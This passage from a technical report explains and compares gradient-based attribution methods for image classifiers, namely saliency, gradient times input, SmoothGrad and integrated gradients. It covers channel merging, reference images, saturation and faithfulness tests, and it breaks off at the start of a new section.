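# Saliency, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on image classifiers: accuracy, cost and the choice of reference

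## Image classifiers, attribution maps and the terms of the comparison

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a score for how much it mattered to one output of an image classifier, and people usually draw the scores as a heatmap. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) counts these maps among the most popular explanations of image classifiers, because heatmaps are easy to look at. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute them, and the results often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

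### From pixels to logits

To a classifier, a colour image is a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function that takes this list, $x$, and returns one number for each class it can name, 1,000 of them for ImageNet. These raw outputs are the logits. A logit $z_c$ can be any real number, and the class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

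$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Attribution methods mostly explain a class's logit rather than its probability. The probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) noted in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when searching for images that a network scores highly as a given class. Attributions based on probability can also understate the contribution of redundant evidence. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) consider an output that squashes the sum of two inputs into the range from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when both inputs are zero. If one input is 100 and the other is zero, the output is practically 1, and the first input accounts for the whole rise of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the output is still practically 1, so each accounts for only 0.25. Before the squashing, each input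 of 100 contributes 100 to the sum in either case.

Each attribution map is specific to one image and one class. If a photograph shows a monkey and a spoon, the maps for the monkey and spoon logits should differ. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) makes the usual choice of explaining the logit of the predicted class.

The methods rely almost entirely on two computations, the forward pass and the backward pass. The forward pass takes the pixel values through the network layer by layer and ends at the logits. The backward pass starts from one logit and applies the chain rule through the same layers in reverse until it reaches the pixels. The result is the gradient, which contains the partial derivative $\partial z_c / \partial x_i$ for every input $x_i$. If that derivative is 0.2 for the red value of some pixel, raising the value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.002. Training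 uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are with respect to the image. One backward pass computes all 150,528 derivatives, whereas estimating them by changing one input at a time would take about that many forward passes.

Simonyan and colleagues motivate the gradient with a linear classifier. If the logit is a weighted sum, $z_c = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ shows how strongly the logit responds to the corresponding input. A deep network is not linear, but for small changes to a particular image it behaves approximately like a weighted sum whose weights are the gradient at that image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at". More precisely, a large gradient means that a small change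 to the pixel would change the logit a lot.

Four methods turn gradients into attribution maps, and a family of rivals replaces the gradient with rules of its own:

- Saliency, from Simonyan and colleagues in 2013, is the gradient itself, in their version without its sign.
- Gradient times input, which Shrikumar and colleagues described in 2016, multiplies each derivative by the value of the input it belongs to.
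- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.
- Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, adds up gradients along a path from a chosen reference image to the input.
- Propagation methods pass the output score back through the layers by special rules. Sebastian Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015, and Shrikumar and colleagues added DeepLIFT in 2016.

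### Three channels, one score

All of these methods score each colour value separately, so a pixel starts with three scores, and the literature has no single rule for merging them. Simonyan and colleagues (2013) keep the largest of the three absolute values, although Shrikumar and colleagues mistakenly describe their rule as the square root of the summed squares. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) adds the absolute values for its saliency maps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) adds the signed scores and then takes the absolute value of the total. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) adds the signed scores and keeps the sign.

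The choice looks like bookkeeping, but it can reorder the pixels completely. Take three pixels with invented scores for red, green and blue:

| Rule | Pixel A (+4, −4, +1) | Pixel B (+2, +1, 0) | Pixel C (−5, 0, −1) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 3 | −6 | B, A, C |
| Absolute value of the sum | 1 | 3 | 6 | C, B, A |
| Sum of absolute values | 9 | 3 | 6 | A, C, B |
| Largest absolute value | 4 | 2 | 5 | C, A, B |

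Pixel A drops to last place under the second rule because its red and green scores cancel. Pixel C moves from last place to first when the minus sign is removed.

The meaning of a negative value depends on the method. A negative raw gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the logit, not that the pixel's present colour counts against the class. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though the ball matters equally in both pictures. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. On MNIST, where the handwritten digits are always white, positive gradients did point to evidence for the class.

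The sign means something different in integrated gradients. Each score is meant as a pixel's contribution to the logit, so a negative score marks a pixel that lowered the logit relative to the reference image. Dropping the sign mixes evidence for the class with evidence against it.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show how much the treatment of negative scores can affect results. They summed the channels of each map and then ranked its pixels twice, once by absolute value and once with every negative score set to zero. They evaluated each ranking by altering pixels in ranked order, using a metric where higher is better. The experiment covered 1,000 ImageNet images and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which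 processes the image as a set of patches.

| Classifier and ranking | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, absolute value | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50, positive part | 0.020 | 0.076 |
| ViT-B/16, absolute value | 0.326 | 0.164 |
| ViT-B/16, positive part | 0.053 | 0.209 |

SmoothGrad beats integrated gradients by about two to one when the ranking ignores the sign of the scores, but loses by about four to one when only positive scores count. The ball example probably explains much of this difference, since SmoothGrad averages raw gradients and so inherits their ambiguous sign. A claim that either method beats the other therefore means little without an account of how the ranking treated the sign.

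Benchmarks differ in how they handle negative attribution. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) compares only the positive parts of maps, because class activation maps, a popular family of methods, have no negative scores. This treats all methods the same formally, but it disadvantages those whose negative scores carry information. Some other processing changes only how a map looks. Smilkov and colleagues and Sturmfels and colleagues both cap scores at the 99th percentile before plotting, because a few extreme pixels would otherwise leave the rest of the picture almost black.

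### What the number zero stands for

Before feeding an image to a classifier, researchers almost always subtract each colour channel's average over the training images, and they usually divide by the standard deviation as well. If raw values run from 0 to 1 and a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes −2, white becomes +2, and zero represents the average. Gevaert and colleagues note that in their tests, setting a pixel to zero is the same as giving it the average colour of the dataset. Simonyan and colleagues also trained on centred images, so when they generated pictures by starting from an all-zero image, they had to add the mean training image back to the result.

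The phrase "zero baseline" is common in this literature, but the colour it refers to depends on the preprocessing. An all-zero image can be black or grey, depending on how the pixel values are scaled. *AGOP as Explanation* calls an all-zero reference standard practice for integrated gradients, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* also adopts one. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss the constant black image as the usual choice, while Gevaert and colleagues give a completely grey image as their example.

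The difference matters because a method that multiplies by the pixel value gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is zero, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier identifies the ball correctly. Centring the data moves this problem from black pixels to pixels of average colour. *Learn to Rank* (2026) runs its tests separately with a black image, a mean-coloured image and a blurred copy of the original.

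### No true map to compare with

Attribution methods cannot be ranked by accuracy against human labels, as classifiers can, because nobody has labelled the pixels of the test photographs with their true importance to a given network. Smilkov and colleagues noted this lack of a ground truth in 2017 and judged their maps by eye. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) gives the same reason for calling evaluation inherently difficult, and Møller, Ibragimov and Igel still describe the verification of attribution maps as an open research question in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026).

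Judging attribution maps by eye can favor a map that outlines the object but misrepresents how the classifier works. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrated this with altered MNIST digits. They set the brightness of the top left corner of each image according to the digit it showed, and a network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy. They then compared two maps. A plain edge detector, which does not use the network, traced the digit neatly, while a variant of integrated gradients highlighted the corner. Most people would prefer the edge detector's map, but the network relied heavily on the corner, as the researchers confirmed by removing that patch from the test images.

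Gevaert and colleagues distinguish a pixel's importance to a particular model from the information it carries about the label. A model may ignore informative pixels or depend on uninformative ones, and an attribution map, as defined here, should reflect each pixel's importance to the model in both cases.

Researchers have no true map to compare an attribution map against, so they alter pixels and watch the output. In the deletion test, they remove pixels in order from the highest-scored down and record how fast the class score falls. A faster fall counts in the map's favour. Papers call the result faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the classifier does. No single test fully measures this, so a faithfulness figure needs the name of its test beside it.

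### Two things called a baseline

The classifier takes exactly 150,528 numbers as input, so the experimenter can't leave a pixel out and must replace it with some other value. Møller and colleagues follow a common standard and write zero when they delete pixels. When they restore pixels one by one, they start from a blurred copy of the original image. Gevaert and colleagues also consider random values. Each option has a drawback. Replacing a pixel with the average colour hardly changes it if it already has that colour, and blurring may leave much of the information in place. Random or constant values can produce images quite unlike those the classifier was trained on.

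In this report, the replacement value is the value that a test gives a removed pixel, and the reference image is the image to which integrated gradients compares the input. Papers call both the baseline, sometimes on the same page. Murphy and Shrestha, for example, compare integrated gradients "with a zero baseline" on a test that uses a "blurred baseline". *Learn to Rank* instead calls the test's replacement images reference images. In many experimental sections, a baseline is another method used for comparison.

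The two quantities share a name because both represent the absence of information, but the reference image is used to produce the scores and the replacement value is used to judge them. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method whose scores are supposed to add up to a prediction, not just integrated gradients, measures them from some reference, whether or not its users state one. Shrikumar and colleagues, for example, interpret gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, which makes zero its unstated reference.

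The method's reference image and the test's replacement colour can be the same, for example both black. The method then gives a black pixel a score of zero, and removing the pixel in the test changes nothing, because it was already black. The two results agree even if the pixel lies in the middle of a black ball that the classifier could not have recognised without that pixel.

In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues computed integrated gradients from several reference images for 1,000 correctly classified photographs, then erased the top-ranked pixels by blurring them or replacing them with the mean colour. References drawn from random noise or from the training images did better than most others. A blurred reference did equally well when the test also erased by blurring. They asked whether a noise reference would gain in the same way from a test that replaces pixels with noise, but did not test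 this. Murphy and Shrestha make a similar point about tabular data, where methods that compute their scores by replacing features have an advantage on tests that replace features. If a method can score well because its reference matches the test's replacement value, a ranking of methods partly reflects how well the two match, and it is not yet known how large this effect is.

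## Saliency, gradient times input and SmoothGrad

Saliency, gradient times input and SmoothGrad all use gradients at the image or close to it. None of them asks the user for a reference image, although gradient times input contains one. A function of a single variable is enough to show how the three differ:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard component of image classifiers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore equals $x$ for inputs up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, evaluate this function at $x = 2$. If $x$ is the brightness of a one-pixel image and $f$ is the logit, raising the brightness from 0 to 2 raises the logit from 0 to 1.

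### Saliency as local sensitivity

Saliency is the derivative of the logit with respect to each input, with or without its sign:

$$S_i(x) = \frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \quad \text{or} \quad \left|\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Computing a saliency map takes one forward pass, one backward pass from the chosen logit, and a rule for merging each pixel's three colour scores. The score is the rate at which the logit changes with brightness. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest absolute scores to lie on the object.

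They tested this in ImageNet's 2013 localisation contest, in which entrants had to draw a box around the object. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object's colours and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background, then used a colour segmentation algorithm to find the rest of the object. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels, and it suggests that saliency tends to fall on or near the object. It is weaker evidence about which pixels the network used. The result also depended on the segmentation step, which they added because saliency may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

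Saliency measures how sensitive the logit is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the logit. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Suppose that capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and that someone puts \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second. But the first investment contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second only \$10,000. The paper calls the derivatives a local attribution and the contributions a global one. Saliency is local, so it is the right tool for finding the smallest change that would alter a prediction, but it can rank pixels in the wrong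 order by their contribution to the logit.

### Saturation

The example function is flat at $x = 2$, so its derivative is 0 and saliency gives the only pixel in the image a score of 0, even though the whole logit depends on it. This problem is called saturation. The output has levelled off, and small changes to the input no longer affect it. Saliency violates a formal requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues draw from this example and call sensitivity. If an input and a reference differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score.

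Real classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network for ImageNet, as an image changes gradually from the reference into a photograph. The output for the correct class climbs early and then flattens. This is expected of a good classifier, since a slightly dimmed photograph of a goldfinch still shows a goldfinch. But the gradient at the photograph is then measured where the output barely changes. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, this is why gradients in practice highlight irrelevant features.

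Redundant evidence makes the problem worse. When the example function takes the sum of two pixels, $f(x_1 + x_2)$, and both pixels are 1, the logit is 1 and both derivatives are 0. Blacking out either pixel alone lowers the sum from 2 to 1 but doesn't change the logit, while blacking out both lowers the logit to 0. So neither a low saliency score nor a test that removes one pixel at a time can show that a pixel is unimportant.

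### Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

$$G_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The extra step after the backward pass is a single multiplication per colour value. It changes the meaning of the score, which now has the same unit as the logit. To see why, estimate what happens to the logit if input $i$ drops to zero and everything else stays the same. The input changes by $-x_i$, and a first-order estimate multiplies that change by the slope:

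$$z_c(x) - z_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \;\approx\; x_i \, \frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The left side is the actual effect of deleting the input, and the right side is gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues show that the actual effect equals $x_i$ times the average slope as that input moves from zero to its present value. Gradient times input uses the slope at the present value instead of the average. The two are equal when the slope is constant over that range. At $x = 0.5$ the example function has slope 1, so the score is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and setting the input to zero does lower the output by 0.5. Multiplying by the input does not correct for saturation, because at $x = 2$ the score is $2 \times 0 = 0$ while the actual effect is 1.

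Sarpong and Commey mistakenly describe the method as the first-order term of an expansion around the origin, the all-zero image. The method takes its gradient at the photograph, so it expands around the photograph to predict the output at zero. An expansion around the origin would use the slope there, which is 1 for the example function and would give a score of $2 \times 1 = 2$, twice the true effect.

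They also write that the scores add up to the change in output only when the classifier is linear, which is slightly too strict. The scores also add up in a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers add to their sums), because doubling every input to such a network doubles its logits. The two constants in the example function allow it to level off. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, gradient times input also gives the same result as one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, a propagation method.

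Gradient times input compares each input with zero, so an input whose value is zero always scores zero, like the black ball on a white background. At $x = 0$ the example function has its full slope of 1, and brightening the pixel would raise the logit, yet the score is $0 \times 1 = 0$. The score is also zero at $x = 2$, where the slope is zero, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the map alone. Because the method measures from zero, adding a constant to every input can also change the map, as an experiment described with the propagation methods shows.

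Ancona and colleagues note that multiplying the gradient by the image often makes the map sharper, but that it is unclear how much of this sharpness comes from the image itself. An edge in the image also appears in the product, even where the gradient has no edge.

Their experiments produced mixed results for the estimate itself. They set random groups of inputs to zero, measured the change in the output, and checked whether the scores in each group added up to a similar figure. On a small fully connected network for MNIST digits, gradient times input approximated the effect of deleting single pixels better than the other gradient-based methods did. On Inception V3, a much larger network for photographs, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the effect. The choice of replacement value is unlikely to explain gradient times input's poor result there, because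 the test replaced deleted inputs with zero, which is also the method's reference.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

Maps of raw gradients usually look speckled, with high scores scattered over both the object and the background. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, still describes the maps of normally trained classifiers as noisy and diffuse. The backward pass computes the derivative exactly, up to rounding, so the noise comes from the derivative itself, which changes abruptly with small changes to the image. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy that a person could not tell from it, and the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated sharply along the way.

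ReLU explains part of this. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space, and the gradient jumps when the image crosses from one region into another. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how this effect grows with depth. They took networks with random weights and a single number as input, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. Neighbouring points had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the plot looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

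They also proved that in a plain ReLU network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, so after ten layers it is about 0.001. Skip connections, which ResNets use to let a signal bypass a layer, slow this decay a great deal. With batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, the correlation in a network with skip connections is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth. For such a network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

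These results apply to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. The theorem also concerns pairs of inputs that share only half of their active neurons, whereas a photograph and a nearly identical copy share almost all of theirs. It gives a plausible reason why deep networks have erratic gradients but does not quantify how erratic a trained classifier's gradients are.

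Training matters as well. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a bound for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function:

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \sup|H''| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

The gradient can change quickly between two nearby images only if $H$ curves sharply or the weights are large. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so for ReLU the bound doesn't limit how quickly the gradient can change.

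The same work tests adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to keep its answer when someone alters the image in the most damaging way within a small limit. It measures the saliency maps with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the index rose from 0.49 to 0.68, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, even though accuracy fell further, from 96.3% to 70.8%. A measure of how much the maps change relative to the logits also got slightly worse on both datasets.

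So at least part of the speckle comes from the classifier, not the method that draws the map. How much of it carries information is still an open question. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the learned model or comes from the limits of the attribution method. This matters for SmoothGrad, which is meant to remove the noise.

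### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every colour value of each copy, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial z_c(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The score is the average sensitivity of the logit in a neighbourhood of the image, and it has the same unit as saliency. The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$, which sets the size of the neighbourhood, and the number of copies $n$, which sets how accurately the average represents it. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level of 10 to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, with about 50 copies. Practice has changed little since 2017, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses 5 to 20%, also with about 50 copies.

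For the example function, the derivative is 1 if a noisy input is below 1 and 0 if it is above, so the average derivative is the probability that noise moves the input from 2 to below 1. At $\sigma = 1$, this is the probability that a normal variable is more than one standard deviation below its mean, which is 0.159. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the input must move more than two standard deviations, and the average is 0.023. Unlike the previous two methods, SmoothGrad gives the pixel a nonzero score, but the score depends on the noise level. It returns to the raw gradient of 0 as $\sigma$ shrinks and approaches 0.5 as $\sigma$ grows without limit.

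The recommended noise levels give even lower scores. If pixel values in the example run from 0 to 2, a noise level of 10 to 20% means a $\sigma$ between 0.2 and 0.4. The score is 0.006 at 0.4 and less than one in a million at 0.2. The example is only loosely comparable to a real network, where noise reaches all 150,528 inputs at once and can push many neurons past their corners together. Still, SmoothGrad can only pick up a slope that the noise reaches, so it does not solve saturation in general.

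The number of copies matters more when few of them land on the slope. With 50 copies and $\sigma = 1$, the score of 0.159 has a standard error of about 0.05, and halving that error takes four times as many copies. With $\sigma = 0.5$, only one copy in 44 lands on the slope on average, so roughly a third of runs with 50 copies would return exactly 0.

Noise also pushes pixels out of their valid range. A black pixel is at the bottom of the range, so half of its noisy copies are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples. It puts the share of this "inherent noise" as high as 12.62%, based on the probability that a sample falls out of bounds. A common solution is to keep the noisy copies within the range, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) prescribes. This avoids impossible colours, though an image full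 of Gaussian grain may still be unlike the classifier's training photographs. However, noise clipped at black no longer averages to zero for dark pixels, so the average gradient loses the exact interpretation described next.

### The gradient of a smoothed classifier

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains SmoothGrad by saying that the noise cancels out in the average while the main signal remains. This assumes a true signal underneath the fluctuations without saying what it is. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, give a more exact account. Define a smoothed classifier whose logit at $x$ is the average of the original logit over noisy copies of $x$:

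$$\tilde{z}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[z_c(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, under mild conditions that image classifiers meet. Hence

$$\frac{\partial \tilde{z}_c(x)}{\partial x_i} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\frac{\partial z_c(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right side from its $n$ samples. As $n$ grows, the map converges to the ordinary gradient of the smoothed classifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that more samples change only the precision, while the shape and width of the noise determine what the map converges to. They construct four alternatives to Gaussian noise. From the same formula, they also derive NoiseGrad, a related method that applies noise to the network's weights instead of the image.

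In the example, the smoothed function at $x = 2$ with $\sigma = 1$ returns 0.917 where the original returns 1, because noise can lower the output but never raise it. The SmoothGrad score is the slope of the smoothed function at that point, 0.159, so it describes the smoothed function exactly, rather than the original. For a photograph, comparing the average logit over the noisy copies with the original logit gives the same kind of check, and it takes almost no extra computation because the forward passes already produce the logits. If the two are far apart, the smoothed classifier approximates the original poorly, however clean its map looks.

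Signed SmoothGrad has the properties of a gradient. It gives the same map for two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal layers differ. Its scores generally do not add up to the output, as Sarpong and Commey note.

### Signed, absolute and squared averages

The formula above averages signed gradients. Smilkov and colleagues then take absolute values to display the result. Sarpong and Commey give a different definition under the same name, with the absolute value inside the average:

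$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial z_c(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right|\,\right]$$

Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. The squared variant averages the squares of the derivatives, which also prevents cancellation and gives extra weight to large values. Three pixels with invented derivatives over 50 noisy copies show how much this can matter:

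| Derivative in the 50 copies | Signed average | Average absolute value | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A: 0.5 in every copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pixel B: +1 in 25 copies, −1 in 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel C: 10 in one copy, 0 in 49 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |

A different pixel ranks first in each column. The signed average favours pixels whose gradients are steady across copies. Pixel B's gradient changes sign from copy to copy, so it cancels out in the signed average, but Pixel B ranks first in the absolute column. Pixel C ranks first in the squared column because of its gradient in a single copy.

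Only the signed average is a gradient of the smoothed classifier. As pixel B brightens, the rises and falls in the logit cancel, so the gradient of the smoothed logit is 0, but the absolute average is 1. The gradient is negative where the smoothed logit falls as a pixel brightens, and the absolute average can't match it there because it is never negative.

An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Squared SmoothGrad is therefore the square of the signed SmoothGrad score plus the variance of the gradient across the noisy copies, which researchers also use as a separate map called VarGrad. Squared SmoothGrad thus gives high scores to pixels with unstable gradients, while signed SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations out. Papers that report results for "SmoothGrad" without saying which average they used may be describing quite different rankings. The example function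 doesn't show this difference because its slope is always 0 or 1, so all three averages are 0.159 at $\sigma = 1$.

### Multiplying by the input, and expected gradients

Like saliency, SmoothGrad has a version that multiplies by the input. One can multiply the finished average by the original image, which gives $2 \times 0.159 = 0.317$ in the example. One can also multiply each gradient by its own noisy copy before averaging:

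$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial z_c(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

This gives only 0.075, because a copy lands on the slope only when noise has made its input small. Both versions keep zero as an implicit reference. An input of zero still scores exactly zero in the first version, but it may not in the second, because its noisy copies are rarely zero.

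*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* connects the noisy-copy version with expected gradients, a method that averages integrated gradients over many reference images. Expected gradients draws a reference image $x'$ from a chosen distribution, picks a random point on the straight line between $x'$ and the photograph, computes the gradient there and multiplies it by $x - x'$. Suppose that the reference images are the photograph plus Gaussian noise, $x' = x + \varepsilon$. The difference $x - x'$ is then $-\varepsilon$, and the score becomes

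$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,\,\alpha}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial z_c\big(x + (1 - \alpha)\,\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

with $\alpha$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. (The article's own formula drops the minus sign, which makes no difference once it plots absolute values.) The two expressions differ in where they compute the gradient and in what they multiply it by. Expected gradients samples the whole line from the noisy copy to the photograph, and SmoothGrad samples only the noisy end. Expected gradients multiplies by the noise with its sign reversed, and this version of SmoothGrad multiplies by the noisy input.

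For the example function at $x = 2$, the scores come out as follows:

| Score | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| SmoothGrad times the original input | 0.317 | 0.046 |
| Noisy input times gradient, averaged | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| Expected gradients, Gaussian references | 0.083 | 0.004 |

Setting the input to zero would lower the output by 1, and no entry is close to that. Expected gradients gives 0.083 because its references are noisy copies of the photograph. By completeness, its total is the output at the photograph (1) minus the average output over those references (0.917).

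The article calls SmoothGrad and expected gradients with Gaussian references "quite similar". Their formulas are similar, but their scores can differ. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns each input's weight, and SmoothGrad times input returns the weight times the input. Expected gradients with Gaussian references returns the weight times the average noise. That average is zero because the noise brightens a pixel as often as it darkens it, so every pixel scores zero. Keeping the references within the valid pixel range upsets this balance for very dark and very bright pixels, but in general, references centred on the photograph compare it with itself.

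The connection suggests a reason why SmoothGrad maps look smooth, which the mathematics of the smoothed classifier does not explain. SmoothGrad averages over nearby images, not neighbouring pixels, so its formula does not require adjacent pixels to have similar scores. In a natural photograph, adjacent pixels are nearly identical, so a network can rely on one and ignore the next. Adding independent noise to every pixel breaks this redundancy and may force the network to use all the pixels in a patch. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* presents this explanation as a possibility and supports it with example maps.

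## Integrated gradients and its reference image

Saliency gives the example pixel a score of 0 and SmoothGrad gives it only slightly more, because both measure slopes at or near the photograph, where the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients also uses slopes far from the photograph, along the line from a reference image to the photograph, so it can attribute importance to a pixel whose effect has saturated. But the user has to choose the reference, and two sensible choices can produce opposite maps.

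### From the reference to the photograph

Sundararajan and colleagues compute the scores in four steps:

1. Choose a reference image $x'$ of the same size as the photograph $x$, for example a black one.
2. Draw a straight line from the reference to the photograph. The image at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. If the reference is black, this is a dimmed copy of the photograph.
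3. Compute the gradient of the logit at evenly spaced points along the line and average the results.
4. Multiply each input's average gradient by the difference between its values in the photograph and the reference.

With more and more points, the average becomes an integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

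When the reference is zero, integrated gradients differs from gradient times input only in using the average slope along the line from the reference to the photograph instead of the slope at the photograph. A pixel's score is still not the effect of deleting that pixel, which depends on the average slope as only that pixel moves to zero, because integrated gradients moves all the pixels together.

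Points along the line contribute unequally. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the running total of the scores for Inception V4 and shows that most of the large gradients occur close to the reference. With a black reference, much of the map therefore depends on very dim copies of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey object that the early part of such a line lies outside the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

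### Completeness

The scores add up to a known total. To see why, let $g(\alpha)$ be the logit at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line:

$$g(\alpha) = z_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

As $\alpha$ grows, input $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$. By the chain rule, the logit changes at the rate

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

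By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, $g(1) - g(0)$. Integrating the sum term by term gives the individual scores, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = z_c(x) - z_c(x')$$

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the logit for the photograph and the logit for the reference. This normally holds even though ReLU networks have corners where the gradient is undefined, because the logit is continuous and the line from the reference to the photograph usually crosses a corner at a single point. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one input differs between the reference and the photograph, that input receives the whole change in the logit. Completeness can also be used to check the computation. If the scores do not add up to the right total, more points are needed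 along the line.

Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. A method that attributed the entire change in the classifier's output to the top left pixel would also satisfy completeness.

### One pixel, two references

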